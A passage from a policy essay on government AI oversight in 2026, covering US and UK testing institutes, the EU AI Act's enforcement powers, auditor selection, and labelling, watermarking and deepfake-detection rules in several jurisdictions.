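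The events of June and early July fit the definition of de facto licensing well, since one company lost its models after releasing them against officials' wishes and another waited for permission. They are weaker evidence of a lasting system, because there were only two cases within a month and both came before the framework existed, when officials were improvising. Later releases would be better evidence, but only if the public knew whether the government had asked for changes or delays and how the developers had responded.

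The motive behind the Fable directive is also disputed. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military uses of its models. The Brennan Center noted questions about whether this fight had played a role in the directive, and the administration's allies denied that it had. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the directive a "standardless export letter" that rested partly on personality conflicts. With a published test result, the government could have shown that it would have treated any company's model the same way.

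*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), written before the directive, offers a more hopeful reading of the June order. It argues that the order rules out mandatory review but creates the government test that mandatory review would need to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

The argument is right that measurement has to come first, but lawmakers would have to solve several problems before they could turn the order's test into a rule. The order's threshold determines only which models are "covered", meaning that they deserve special attention. There is no second threshold at which the government would ask a developer to wait. The test covers only hacking, so it would not support a rule about help with biological weapons. Because the process is classified, a developer couldn't run the test itself, and a court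 might find it difficult to review the result in public.

J. Benton Heath, writing in Just Security, raises a different concern, that large developers may like the arrangement because they help design the framework and choose the trusted partners, while smaller competitors have no assured place. On this view, a company's consent is poor evidence that the system serves the public. The events of June complicate the argument, because two of the largest developers lost sales, at least temporarily. But a company can dislike a particular delay and still prefer a system it helps design.

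Several of these critics want the government to have a clearer legal power. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Londoño also asks for a law, with narrow criteria that apply only to significant risks. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

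### Europe's legal power and Britain's cooperation

The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission legal powers over general-purpose models. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office.

| | American agreements | EU AI Act | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes, if the developer agrees | No general right | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Access without safeguards | Often, by agreement | The Office can demand technical access, including source code | By agreement |
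| Information about training | No public commitment | Developers must document training and provide the records on request | By agreement |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty in the announced terms | A fine | No penalty |

The Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

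If the Office suspects that a model is much better at hacking than its developer's records suggest, it can ask for more documents and discuss the problem with the company. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can send a formal request for access, giving its reasons, a deadline and the possible fine. The Office's staff or outside experts appointed by the Commission can then test the model. If the results raise serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

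The maximum fine for refusing access is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. That should persuade most companies to cooperate, and a company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic had no comparable published procedure to rely on in June.

The European power has a gap before a model's release, when the American agreements are most useful. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer doesn't need the Office's approval to release one. The Office may therefore have to begin its evaluation after customers have started using the model. If the model is open-weight, a withdrawal order at that point could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

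The EU AI Act's duties on developers of new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. By early December 2026, its AI Office had held those powers for four months, and it is not clear whether it had used them to evaluate a model. Even with legal power, the Office has to acquire the engineers, test questions and secure computers that an evaluation needs, just as an institute without such power does.

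Britain's AISI can test AI models, but no law obliges developers to cooperate with it. Voluntary cooperation has so far given it a good deal of access. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI can offer developers useful findings in return, and those that want to reassure British customers have another reason to take part. But developers can stop cooperating, and there were reports in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models.

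Britain's access also depends on the American government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The June directive had already barred every foreign national from Fable 5. Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments, so AISI's British staff would have lost access to a model whose safeguards they had just helped to test.

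## Who checks the government's testers?

A government can mislead the public about AI models without falsifying any scores. Suppose a state institute runs 20 tests on an American model and a Chinese model that are equally good. The American model will come out ahead on about ten of them by chance. If the institute publishes only those ten results, the accurate scores will give the false impression that the American model is better, and outsiders can't tell unless they know which tests the institute ran.

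A government can also keep results to itself. South Korea's interior ministry, for example, has published no false alarm rate for its election detector.

The government can also let a tool deteriorate. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, shares responsibility for the classified hacking test that President Trump ordered in June 2026. According to the Brennan Center, his administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Ball and Frazier's plan for voluntary testing also relied on CISA.

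### Three names and no permanent director

When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he also promised that the centre would go on evaluating commercial AI systems (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It did, and published its DeepSeek reports under the new name. The later change to CAISSI is even weaker evidence about the centre's independence, because it followed a government-wide change of term that the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 29 September.

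The changes of director matter more. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, also became its acting director. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, when the Associated Press published an investigation that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An acting director who also runs NIST has little time to argue with the White House about a test report.

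The centre is also short of money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Both figures are well below the roughly $22 million that DARPA's SemaFor programme received in 2023.

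### What stopped in June

In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the president's new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, links the pause to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which doesn't explain why the public reports were paused.

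The halt was only partial. In July the centre published assessments of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AISI, of Kimi K3, and in November it released its draft guide to uplift studies. But it has published no comparable report on Anthropic's Fable 5, although it tested that model's safeguards.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with a fear of misuse. The Kimi K3 assessment, published shortly before anyone could download the model, revealed that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. That finding is more useful to a criminal than a score for Fable 5, since Anthropic can block requests and close accounts. The administration may have thought warnings about Chinese models were worth the risk.

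Even the centre's reports on Chinese models seem to have narrowed. In a letter to Lutnick in August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to research this and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

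Republicans objected too. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd supported the National Security Agency's role in classified testing but wanted the centre to publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed out that its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models.

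Officials had described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the June order. The White House said on 3 August that its testing framework was final, but three months later the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

### Closer to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, ABC News reported. Their account fits an earlier report, relayed by Reuters on 12 October, that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

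A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. This argument has some merit. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, but Transformer found little sign that those tests influenced the decision. Testers who work closer to the decision-makers might have more influence, and supporters of the move think it could also bring the centre more money.

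But Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April, two months before the Fable dispute. If they accepted, their involvement did not give the tests much influence in June.

Cairncross's role is more worrying. According to Gizmodo, he was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing. The Information reported that his office also sent the November letter denying Protect Democracy key documents about the testing framework. Under the October plan, he would supervise some of the testers. Critics fear that the centre could change or play down its findings to suit the AI industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered result, but outsiders would have trouble finding one without published results.

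### Britain's larger institute

The Associated Press put AISI's budget at about eight times the American centre's. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's, counting the loan. Both comparisons imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About $80 million to $90 million |
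| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISSI's |
| Legal footing | No formal authorisation from Congress | Part of a government department, without regulatory powers |
| Results published in 2026 | Mostly on Chinese models | On named American and Chinese models |
| Access to unreleased models | Depends on developers' consent | Depends on developers' consent |

The difference in resources may already affect what the two institutes find. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from the American centre. This evidence is only suggestive, because the companies write these documents and the American testers may have reported some findings through classified channels.

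AISI isn't independent of politicians either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. These links probably help AISI's findings reach ministers, but similar links worry critics of the American plan. The practical difference is that AISI now publishes detailed results, though a future government could return it to the secrecy of its first two years without new legislation.

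AISI also faces pressure because it depends on developers for access to their models. If a harsh report might lead a company to withhold early access to its next model, AISI's staff have a reason to soften the wording. The public would not see any sentences removed before publication.

### What needs to stay secret

Testers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can answer 40 percent of them without having seen them before. If 50 of the questions leak into its training data and it memorises the answers, it gets those 50 right and 60 of the other 150, so its score rises to 55 percent. The Associated Press compared AI testing with the American government's car crash tests, whose data is public. Advance knowledge is less of a problem in crash tests, because the carmaker still has to build a car that protects its passengers.

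This is a reason to hide the questions but not the scores, since nobody can train a model to cheat by showing it a score. A tester can also publish some questions after using them and write replacements. If later models do much better on the published questions than on equally hard secret ones, the published ones have probably leaked into their training data.

Details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards need more care. Testers can send them to the developer first and publish them after a fix, as security researchers often do with software flaws. They can publish a summary sooner. For example, AISI reported how many steps of a simulated attack Mythos Preview completed, which helps companies decide how urgently to improve their security without showing criminals how to carry out the attack.

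Tests about weapons are the hardest to publish safely. A list of the biological tasks that a model passed and failed might show someone where the model would help most. For these tests, an institute could publish only whether the model crossed a threshold set in advance. Some tests may also draw on secret intelligence. Budd noted that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so a developer may not learn how its own model did.

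An institute can make a secret test easier to check by publishing a hash of the question file before testing begins. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string. A judge or a legislative committee with security clearance could later compute the hash again. If it matched the published one, nobody had changed the questions after seeing the scores. The hash wouldn't show whether the questions were good, so somebody with technical knowledge would still need to read them.

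### A law that leaves publication optional

Congress has never formally authorised the American centre, as FedScoop points out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee approved by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, would do so. But it would not give the centre much independence.

The Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the director. The bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. The director could publish evaluations but wouldn't have to, so an administration that wanted them withheld could appoint someone unlikely to publish them.

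One provision addresses the White House's complaint about coordination. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, so the testers could reach decision-makers without working for them.

The confidentiality clause could cause more trouble, because the centre could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent. If a court decided that this covered test results for a model the developer had supplied, the developer could block publication of a bad score. The bill also forbids any American government body, federal or local, to use such information to regulate the developer's related activities. The centre's tests would therefore be a poor first step towards regulation, since officials who measured a danger could not use the developer's information to write a rule for it.

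The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported. The bill would also let the centre hire up to 15 special experts outside normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that proposal too. This whole section of the bill would expire after five years.

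A fixed term for the director might not offer much protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss agency leaders, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A legal duty to publish a summary by a set date, or explain the refusal to Congress, may protect better because it would bind whoever held the job.

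### Checking one institute with another

A second institute can repeat a test without waiting for Congress to act. The American bill would let the centre share information and exchange staff with its foreign counterparts, except those in adversary countries, but other countries don't need that permission to test open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute and the private firm Irregular both tested GLM-5.3 after its release, so neither the American government nor the Chinese developer could have suppressed every outside result.

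This works much less well for closed models, because their developers decide who can test them. The American government can also interfere, as it did with Fable 5. A second opinion before release is therefore hardest to get for the models where it would be most useful.

AISI and the American centre tested Kimi K3 together, so they could have made the same mistake. They could check each other better by agreeing on the tasks, running them separately and exchanging scores only after both have finished.

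### Assessors inside the companies

Private testers now have deeper access to some companies than governments have disclosed having. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

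Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks on behalf of a regulator. METR's staff have comparable access, but they lack an examiner's legal authority and are there because Anthropic agreed to it. Even a narrow redaction can remove the most important number on a page. METR could reduce this problem by stating in each report how much Anthropic had removed and whether the missing material would change its conclusions.

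OpenAI followed with a different arrangement, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Even a short delay could matter. If assessors find a weakness a week before a launch and publish a month after finding it, customers will have used the model for three weeks without knowing about the weakness.

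Four groups are less likely than one to miss a fault, unless it falls outside the scope of all four. METR's presence at both companies should help it notice when one has weaker safeguards. But these assessors can't fully replace the state's testers, because some questions about weapons depend on classified knowledge.

### Who chooses the auditor?

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh base the Federation of American Scientists' proposal on the objection that developers choose their own outside assessors. They exaggerate when they say AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies and the vendors those companies select, since AISI belongs to neither group. But they are right to worry about incentives, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client.

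One proposal is a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign one to each audit. An auditor could then criticise a company without fearing that it would hire someone friendlier next time. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system.

The draft Great American AI Act would instead require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks and retain a licensed auditor to check that they met these transparency requirements, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The American testing centre would certify the auditors. This duty is stronger than an opt-in scheme, but a developer that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Developers also wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer.

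Congress could combine the two by requiring large developers to be audited and letting the clearinghouse choose the auditor. Under the purely voluntary version, a developer with something to hide could opt out. Even the combined version would leave a federal body in charge, and a president who wanted lenient audits could appoint someone who would accredit lenient auditors. Publishing the accreditation standards and choosing each auditor by lot would make that harder to do unnoticed.

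## When do a state's own tools do better than rules on developers?

Suppose someone uses a commercial AI service to make a video in which a mayor announces that the tap water is unsafe. A state detector could check the clip only after it was made. A labelling duty applies earlier, because it requires the company to mark every video its service generates. If the mark survives until the clip reaches a newsroom, a journalist can identify the clip as AI-generated in seconds, without judging the mayor's lip movements.

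### How a mark works

A caption reading "AI-generated" warns viewers, but anyone can crop it out. Machine-readable marks come in two main forms, signed metadata and watermarks.

Signed metadata is a record attached to the video file that lists the tool that made the video and the time it was made. The company computes a hash of the video and signs the hash and the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and if somebody edits the video, its hash no longer matches the signed one.

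A watermark is embedded in the content, as a pattern of tiny changes to pixels or sound. In text, the pattern has to be in the choice of words. In one common design, the language model uses a secret key to split its vocabulary in half before it chooses each token (a word or part of a word), and slightly favours one half. The split changes from token to token, so readers don't notice a pattern. Someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of 7. A passage with 130 almost certainly has the watermark, because chance would produce that many less than once in 50,000 passages. A 50-token passage with the same proportion would have about 33, and chance would produce that many about once in 60 passages.

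Short texts are hard to watermark reliably. According to PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines* (2026), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. For images, audio and video, they must use both signed metadata and a watermark. Using both helps because uploading a file can strip its metadata but leave the watermark intact.

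Checking for a watermark takes very few resources, and whoever checks can set the false alarm rate in advance by choosing how many favoured tokens to require. But somebody has to measure a detector's false alarm rate on real material, and again as cameras and generators change.

### What a missing mark means

A clip with no mark may be authentic, or it may come from a service whose owner ignores the law or from an open-weight model whose user removed the watermarking step. People also strip marks afterwards. Filming a screen with a phone removes the metadata, and cropping or compression can weaken a watermark. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token passage, the number of favoured tokens falls from 130 to about 115, a count that one unwatermarked passage in 50 would reach by chance.

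Platforms often remove metadata by accident when they process an upload. The European code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve it. Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools for removing marks, but this promise doesn't bind anyone else.

Marks can also mislead people about authentic material. If someone uses an AI editor to remove a passer-by from a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe, the file may then carry a valid mark, which the minister can cite as proof that the recording is fake. The EU's visible labels distinguish "AI GENERATED" from "AI MODIFIED", but viewers could not tell from the second label that the bribe was real.

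A detector needs no cooperation from the maker, so it can examine clips that have no readable mark, but it makes errors and goes out of date. Checking for marks first also raises the share of the detector's flags that are wrong, because it removes fakes from the pool but no authentic videos. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 videos, 1,000 of them AI-generated, and 800 of those still have a readable mark. Software finds the 800 at once. A detector that is right 92 percent of the time, on both fakes and authentic videos, then examines the other 9,200. It catches 184 of the 200 unmarked fakes and wrongly flags 720 authentic videos.

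Together, the marks and the detector find 984 of the 1,000 fakes, compared with 920 for the detector alone. But only 20 percent of the detector's flags are right when it checks just the unmarked videos, compared with 56 percent when it checks every video. As more companies obey a labelling law, a flag on an unmarked video becomes less likely to be right. The real share of correct flags could be even lower than 20 percent, since someone who works to avoid a mark may also try to fool the detector.

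Checking files for marks has a similar problem as long as each company uses its own system. If a fact-checker had to query 100 tools, and each wrongly found its own mark in one authentic file in 1,000, about 10 percent of authentic files would get at least one false match. Signatories of the European code have until 2 February 2027 to make their tools work together, for example through a shared service.

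Under the code, the companies pay for this checking. They must offer it free to the public, although small providers may charge heavy users. Authorities, journalists and researchers get unlimited free checks. The code's drafters decided that detectors that work without a mark were not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements.

### Labelling rules in four jurisdictions

| | In force | Who has to mark or label | Penalty |
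|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks from systems already on the market | Developers mark what their systems generate, and those who publish deepfakes label them | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Companies that provide AI services | Up to 30 million won, with fines generally deferred for at least a year |
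| China | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and people who post | Set by existing laws |
| India | 20 February 2026 | AI services and platforms | Loss of legal protection for what users post |

The EU has the most evidence of what companies intend to do. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). The section on machine-readable marks has 103 of these signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Synthesia, which makes talking avatars, signed it too. Its competitor HeyGen, whose images all three free classifiers in the Rettinger study failed to detect, is not on the list. The code is voluntary, so HeyGen can comply with the law in another way.

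A signature shows only that a company has promised to comply. The deadline for existing systems was 2 December 2026, three days before this was written, so there has been little time to check whether their marks are present and survive ordinary use. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that the law doesn't require labels on material published before the duty began, so unmarked AI content will also stay online for years.

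South Korea's AI Basic Act is much weaker in practice. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* puts the maximum fine for failing to label AI-generated content at about $20,400, which is trivial for a large company. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the ministry in charge can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. But during the grace period the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. Without investigations, the ministry has little way of knowing who complies.

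The law firm Shin & Kim points out that the Act also excludes ordinary users, so it doesn't cover someone who strips a mark from a clip and reposts it. The separate election ban could still apply.

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require AI services to add visible labels and a record in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for that record. If the record is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI generation, the platform must tell viewers that the content may be synthetic. This part of the labelling duty therefore relies on detection, which makes errors.

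### India writes rules while its detectors are in development

India's labelling duty relies even more explicitly on detection. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) describes the amended IT Rules, which the government issued on 10 February 2026 and brought into force ten days later. The rules cover realistic synthetic images, video and sound, but not text or routine editing. An earlier draft required visual labels to fill at least 10 percent of the picture, but the final rules instead require a "clear and prominent" label, and permanent metadata where feasible.

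Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask people to declare whether an upload is AI-generated, and must check the answer with technical tools. When someone has lied or forgotten to declare, the tool will often have no mark to read. A platform that fails in these duties may lose its safe harbour, which protects it from liability for its users' posts.

The rules also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. For sensitive cases such as nudity or impersonation, platforms have two hours. These deadlines address the slow removals that weaken South Korea's election ban. They also leave little time to look for an original recording, so a cautious platform will probably delete content before checking it.

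The government is also paying for tools, though not all of them are for detecting deepfakes. In July 2026 a minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that the government had approved 13 responsible-AI projects for deepfake detection, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). But SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), an exam-preparation site's summary of a government release, lists projects on bias, privacy and "machine unlearning", removing unwanted information from a trained model.

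Three of the projects are clearly detectors. The government chose to fund them and two others from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Two Indian Institutes of Technology, in Jodhpur and Madras, are building Saakshya, which combines several AI agents. The institute in Kharagpur is working on detecting fake voices in real time. AI Vishleshak covers audio, video and forged handwritten signatures, and its developers want it to explain its results and resist deliberate attempts to fool it.

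AI Vishleshak has the best chance of everyday use because one of its developers, Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service, is also a likely user. South Korea's Aegis likewise has a likely user from the start. The voice detector could also fill a gap if its developers train it on Indian languages, since the audio detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* did worse on non-English speech.

The 13 projects were still under development in January 2026, a month before the new rules took effect, according to Storyboard18. Prasada's July statement, as IANS reported it, gave no accuracy figures and did not name an agency that was using the detectors. For now, then, the government is relying on the rules, and platforms have to find their own tools to comply with them. The government has also kept adding guidance. Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026) reported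 that in November it asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content, less than two weeks after a similar request to television channels.

A finished state detector could help the government check whether platforms verify declarations properly. The government can also demand that content be deleted within three hours, and the detector would give it its own technical finding to justify the demand. That is another reason for outsiders to test the detector before the government uses it.

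### Who knows, who can act and who pays

A law can require AI developers to test their own models and report the results, or the state can do the testing itself, as AISI does.

The developer knows more about the model, including what went into the training data. It can also test the model during training and see how customers misuse it. State testers may know more about the threat, especially where the details are classified, and they can run the same test on competitors' models. But they may not know that a new model exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials learning of it. It also recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with protection for whistleblowers.

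Only the developer can retrain the model or improve its safeguards, and state testers need someone else's legal power to stop a release.

Taxpayers pay for state testing, which costs roughly $80 million to $90 million a year at AISI. Mandatory company testing moves much of the cost to developers. This is fairer, since they profit from the model, but it is harder on small companies. The state still has to pay for staff who can judge the quality of the companies' reports.

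A state could check developers' reports fairly cheaply by repeating a sample of the tests. Suppose a developer has to run 50 tests and misreports five. If state testers repeat five tests chosen at random, they have a 42 percent chance of including at least one that was misreported. If they repeat ten, the chance is 69 percent. A developer facing a large fine might not take that risk. This arrangement needs a law that requires developers to report their results and a state laboratory that can rerun the tests.

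The EU's recent changes to its AI Act reflect this need for staff. The text (Council of the European Union, 2026) calls on the Commission to give its AI Office enough money and permanent technical experts, although this request is in the introductory recitals and sets no budget. Under the same text, a new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate compliance testing, which might otherwise be illegal.

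### Can testing replace a licence?

In May 2026, as the White House considered reviewing models before release, several writers argued that the American testing centre made a licence unnecessary. In the Washington Examiner article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the centre an "early alert system" that lets the government check companies' claims without rigid rules. Loesel (2026) made a similar case in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank.

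Loesel's main evidence is China's experience. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public generative AI services. Regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values", so registration became licensing. Loesel fears that an American review could grow in the same way, with officials first asking for protection against cyberattacks and later objecting to a model's opinions.

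The Chinese example is a good reason not to assume that a light requirement will stay light, but the same caution applies to voluntary testing. Within weeks of both articles, the US government used export controls to take two models offline, although it already had voluntary testing agreements. Londoño and Loesel could fairly reply that officials abandoned the approach the two of them recommended, but a test can replace a licence only if the government is willing to accept the result.

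Testing can replace rules on developers more easily for some dangers than for others. If testers find that a model can exploit a flaw in hospital software, the hospital can install an update before the model's release. No similar update can protect the public if they find that the model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. The main protection then is to make the developer fix or withhold the model, which a warning alone can't do.

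In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) analyse the stronger alternative, approval regulation, in which a company has to demonstrate that its model is safe before the government allows a release. They compare it with the certification of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. The biggest practical difference from voluntary testing is that a developer with inconclusive results has to wait because it hasn't shown that the model is safe, whereas under voluntary testing it can release the model because nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

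Inconclusive results will be common, because testers can't prove that a model lacks an ability. Approval regulation therefore gives more protection but risks keeping harmless models off the market. Mark and Scher think approval regulation could survive a constitutional challenge in the United States if Congress passed a law, but they acknowledge that official procedures may be too slow for AI.

### Measuring before regulating

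Whittlestone and Clark first made the best-known argument for building state capacity in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Whittlestone was at Cambridge University, and Clark was at Anthropic, which now has a commercial interest in how governments test models. They compared AI with inflation and traffic, which governments constantly measure to manage them. They predicted that without similar measurements of AI, new systems would surprise officials, who would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

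Measurement can also change companies' behaviour without a law. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of Gender Shades, a 2018 study that found commercial face-analysis systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM updated its system in response. The study built on data and methods from NIST, so government work helped outsiders put pressure on a company. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that governments could go further and publish rankings, which would help buyers and embarrass the makers of bad systems.

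Under their plan, according to a footnote, governments would test what an ordinary customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to company information. This limit matters more now, because customer access is enough to test a face-recognition product but not to test a frontier model before release or with its safeguards switched off.

Rules that depend on a model's abilities require a government to keep testing, because companies update their systems after release. Other rules don't need this kind of measurement. The EU can require a company to mark its AI-generated videos without first measuring how many people are deceived by fake videos. It can also require a developer to report a serious incident.

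For frontier models, reporting rules may have to come before good measurements. *The Closing Window* treats mandatory reporting as a way to get the information that later restrictions would need. It also says that researchers have only begun to work out how AI could cause catastrophes, and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. A government that waited for good measurements before passing any rule could wait a long time, partly because it would have no right to the information it needed.

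### Have tools delayed rules?

Londoño also thinks that because the government already has the testing centre, it can avoid strict rules until people understand the technology's benefits. Someone who wants strict rules could accept the same reasoning and conclude that a testing institute gives politicians an excuse to do nothing. Showing that this has happened would take evidence such as a minister citing the tool as a reason to shelve a bill, since a country could have a tool and no law for other reasons.

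In September 2025, South Korea announced a grace period on fines under its AI Basic Act. The official reason was to give companies time to prepare, and had nothing to do with detectors. The country looks like a possible case of detectors replacing rules on developers only because it had new deepfake detectors by July. The science ministry wanted an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. But *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the government refused to suspend the law's regulatory provisions.

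India went ahead with its rules before its detectors were finished. The US order of June 2026 comes closer to replacing rules on developers with state tools, because it set up a test and ruled out using the order for licensing. But President Trump already opposed mandatory testing. Loesel notes that within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump rescinded the Biden-era requirement to share safety results.

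Britain is the strongest candidate, because AISI's 2024 progress report presented research as a step before regulation. Waiting was therefore part of the strategy, but ministers might not have passed a law any sooner without the institute. They gave the opposite reason for not acting on deepfakes of politicians, saying that they had no reliable tool.

None of the four is a clear case of a government delaying a rule because it had a tool. The risk is still plausible. It would be easier to judge if governments that chose to test first said what result would lead them to regulate.

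### Matching the instrument to the harm

A state's own tools are more useful than rules when the developer is anonymous or abroad but officials can get hold of what it made. Rules work best when the law can reach the developer and the developer has information that the state lacks.

Labelling a sexual deepfake does little for the woman it depicts, because the image can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. She doesn't need a detector to know that either, although the police may need one for evidence. The EU has therefore banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Developers of systems meant for other purposes have to take "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent such images. These rules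 can shut down a company that sells a "nudifying" app, but they can't remove a model that people have already downloaded.

| Harm | Can the law reach the maker? | Can the state observe the harm? | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading AI-generated advert made with a large commercial service | Yes | Yes, if the marks survive | A labelling duty |
| A fake video of a candidate from an anonymous account | Often not | On public sites, but rarely in closed chats | A detector, human review and a power to request deletion |
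| A sexual deepfake of a private person | Often the company behind the app, less often the user | Mostly through victims' reports | A ban on the apps and fast removal, with a detector for investigators |
| Help with weapons from a closed frontier model | Yes, if the developer is within the state's jurisdiction | Only with access to the model | Mandatory company testing that state testers can check |
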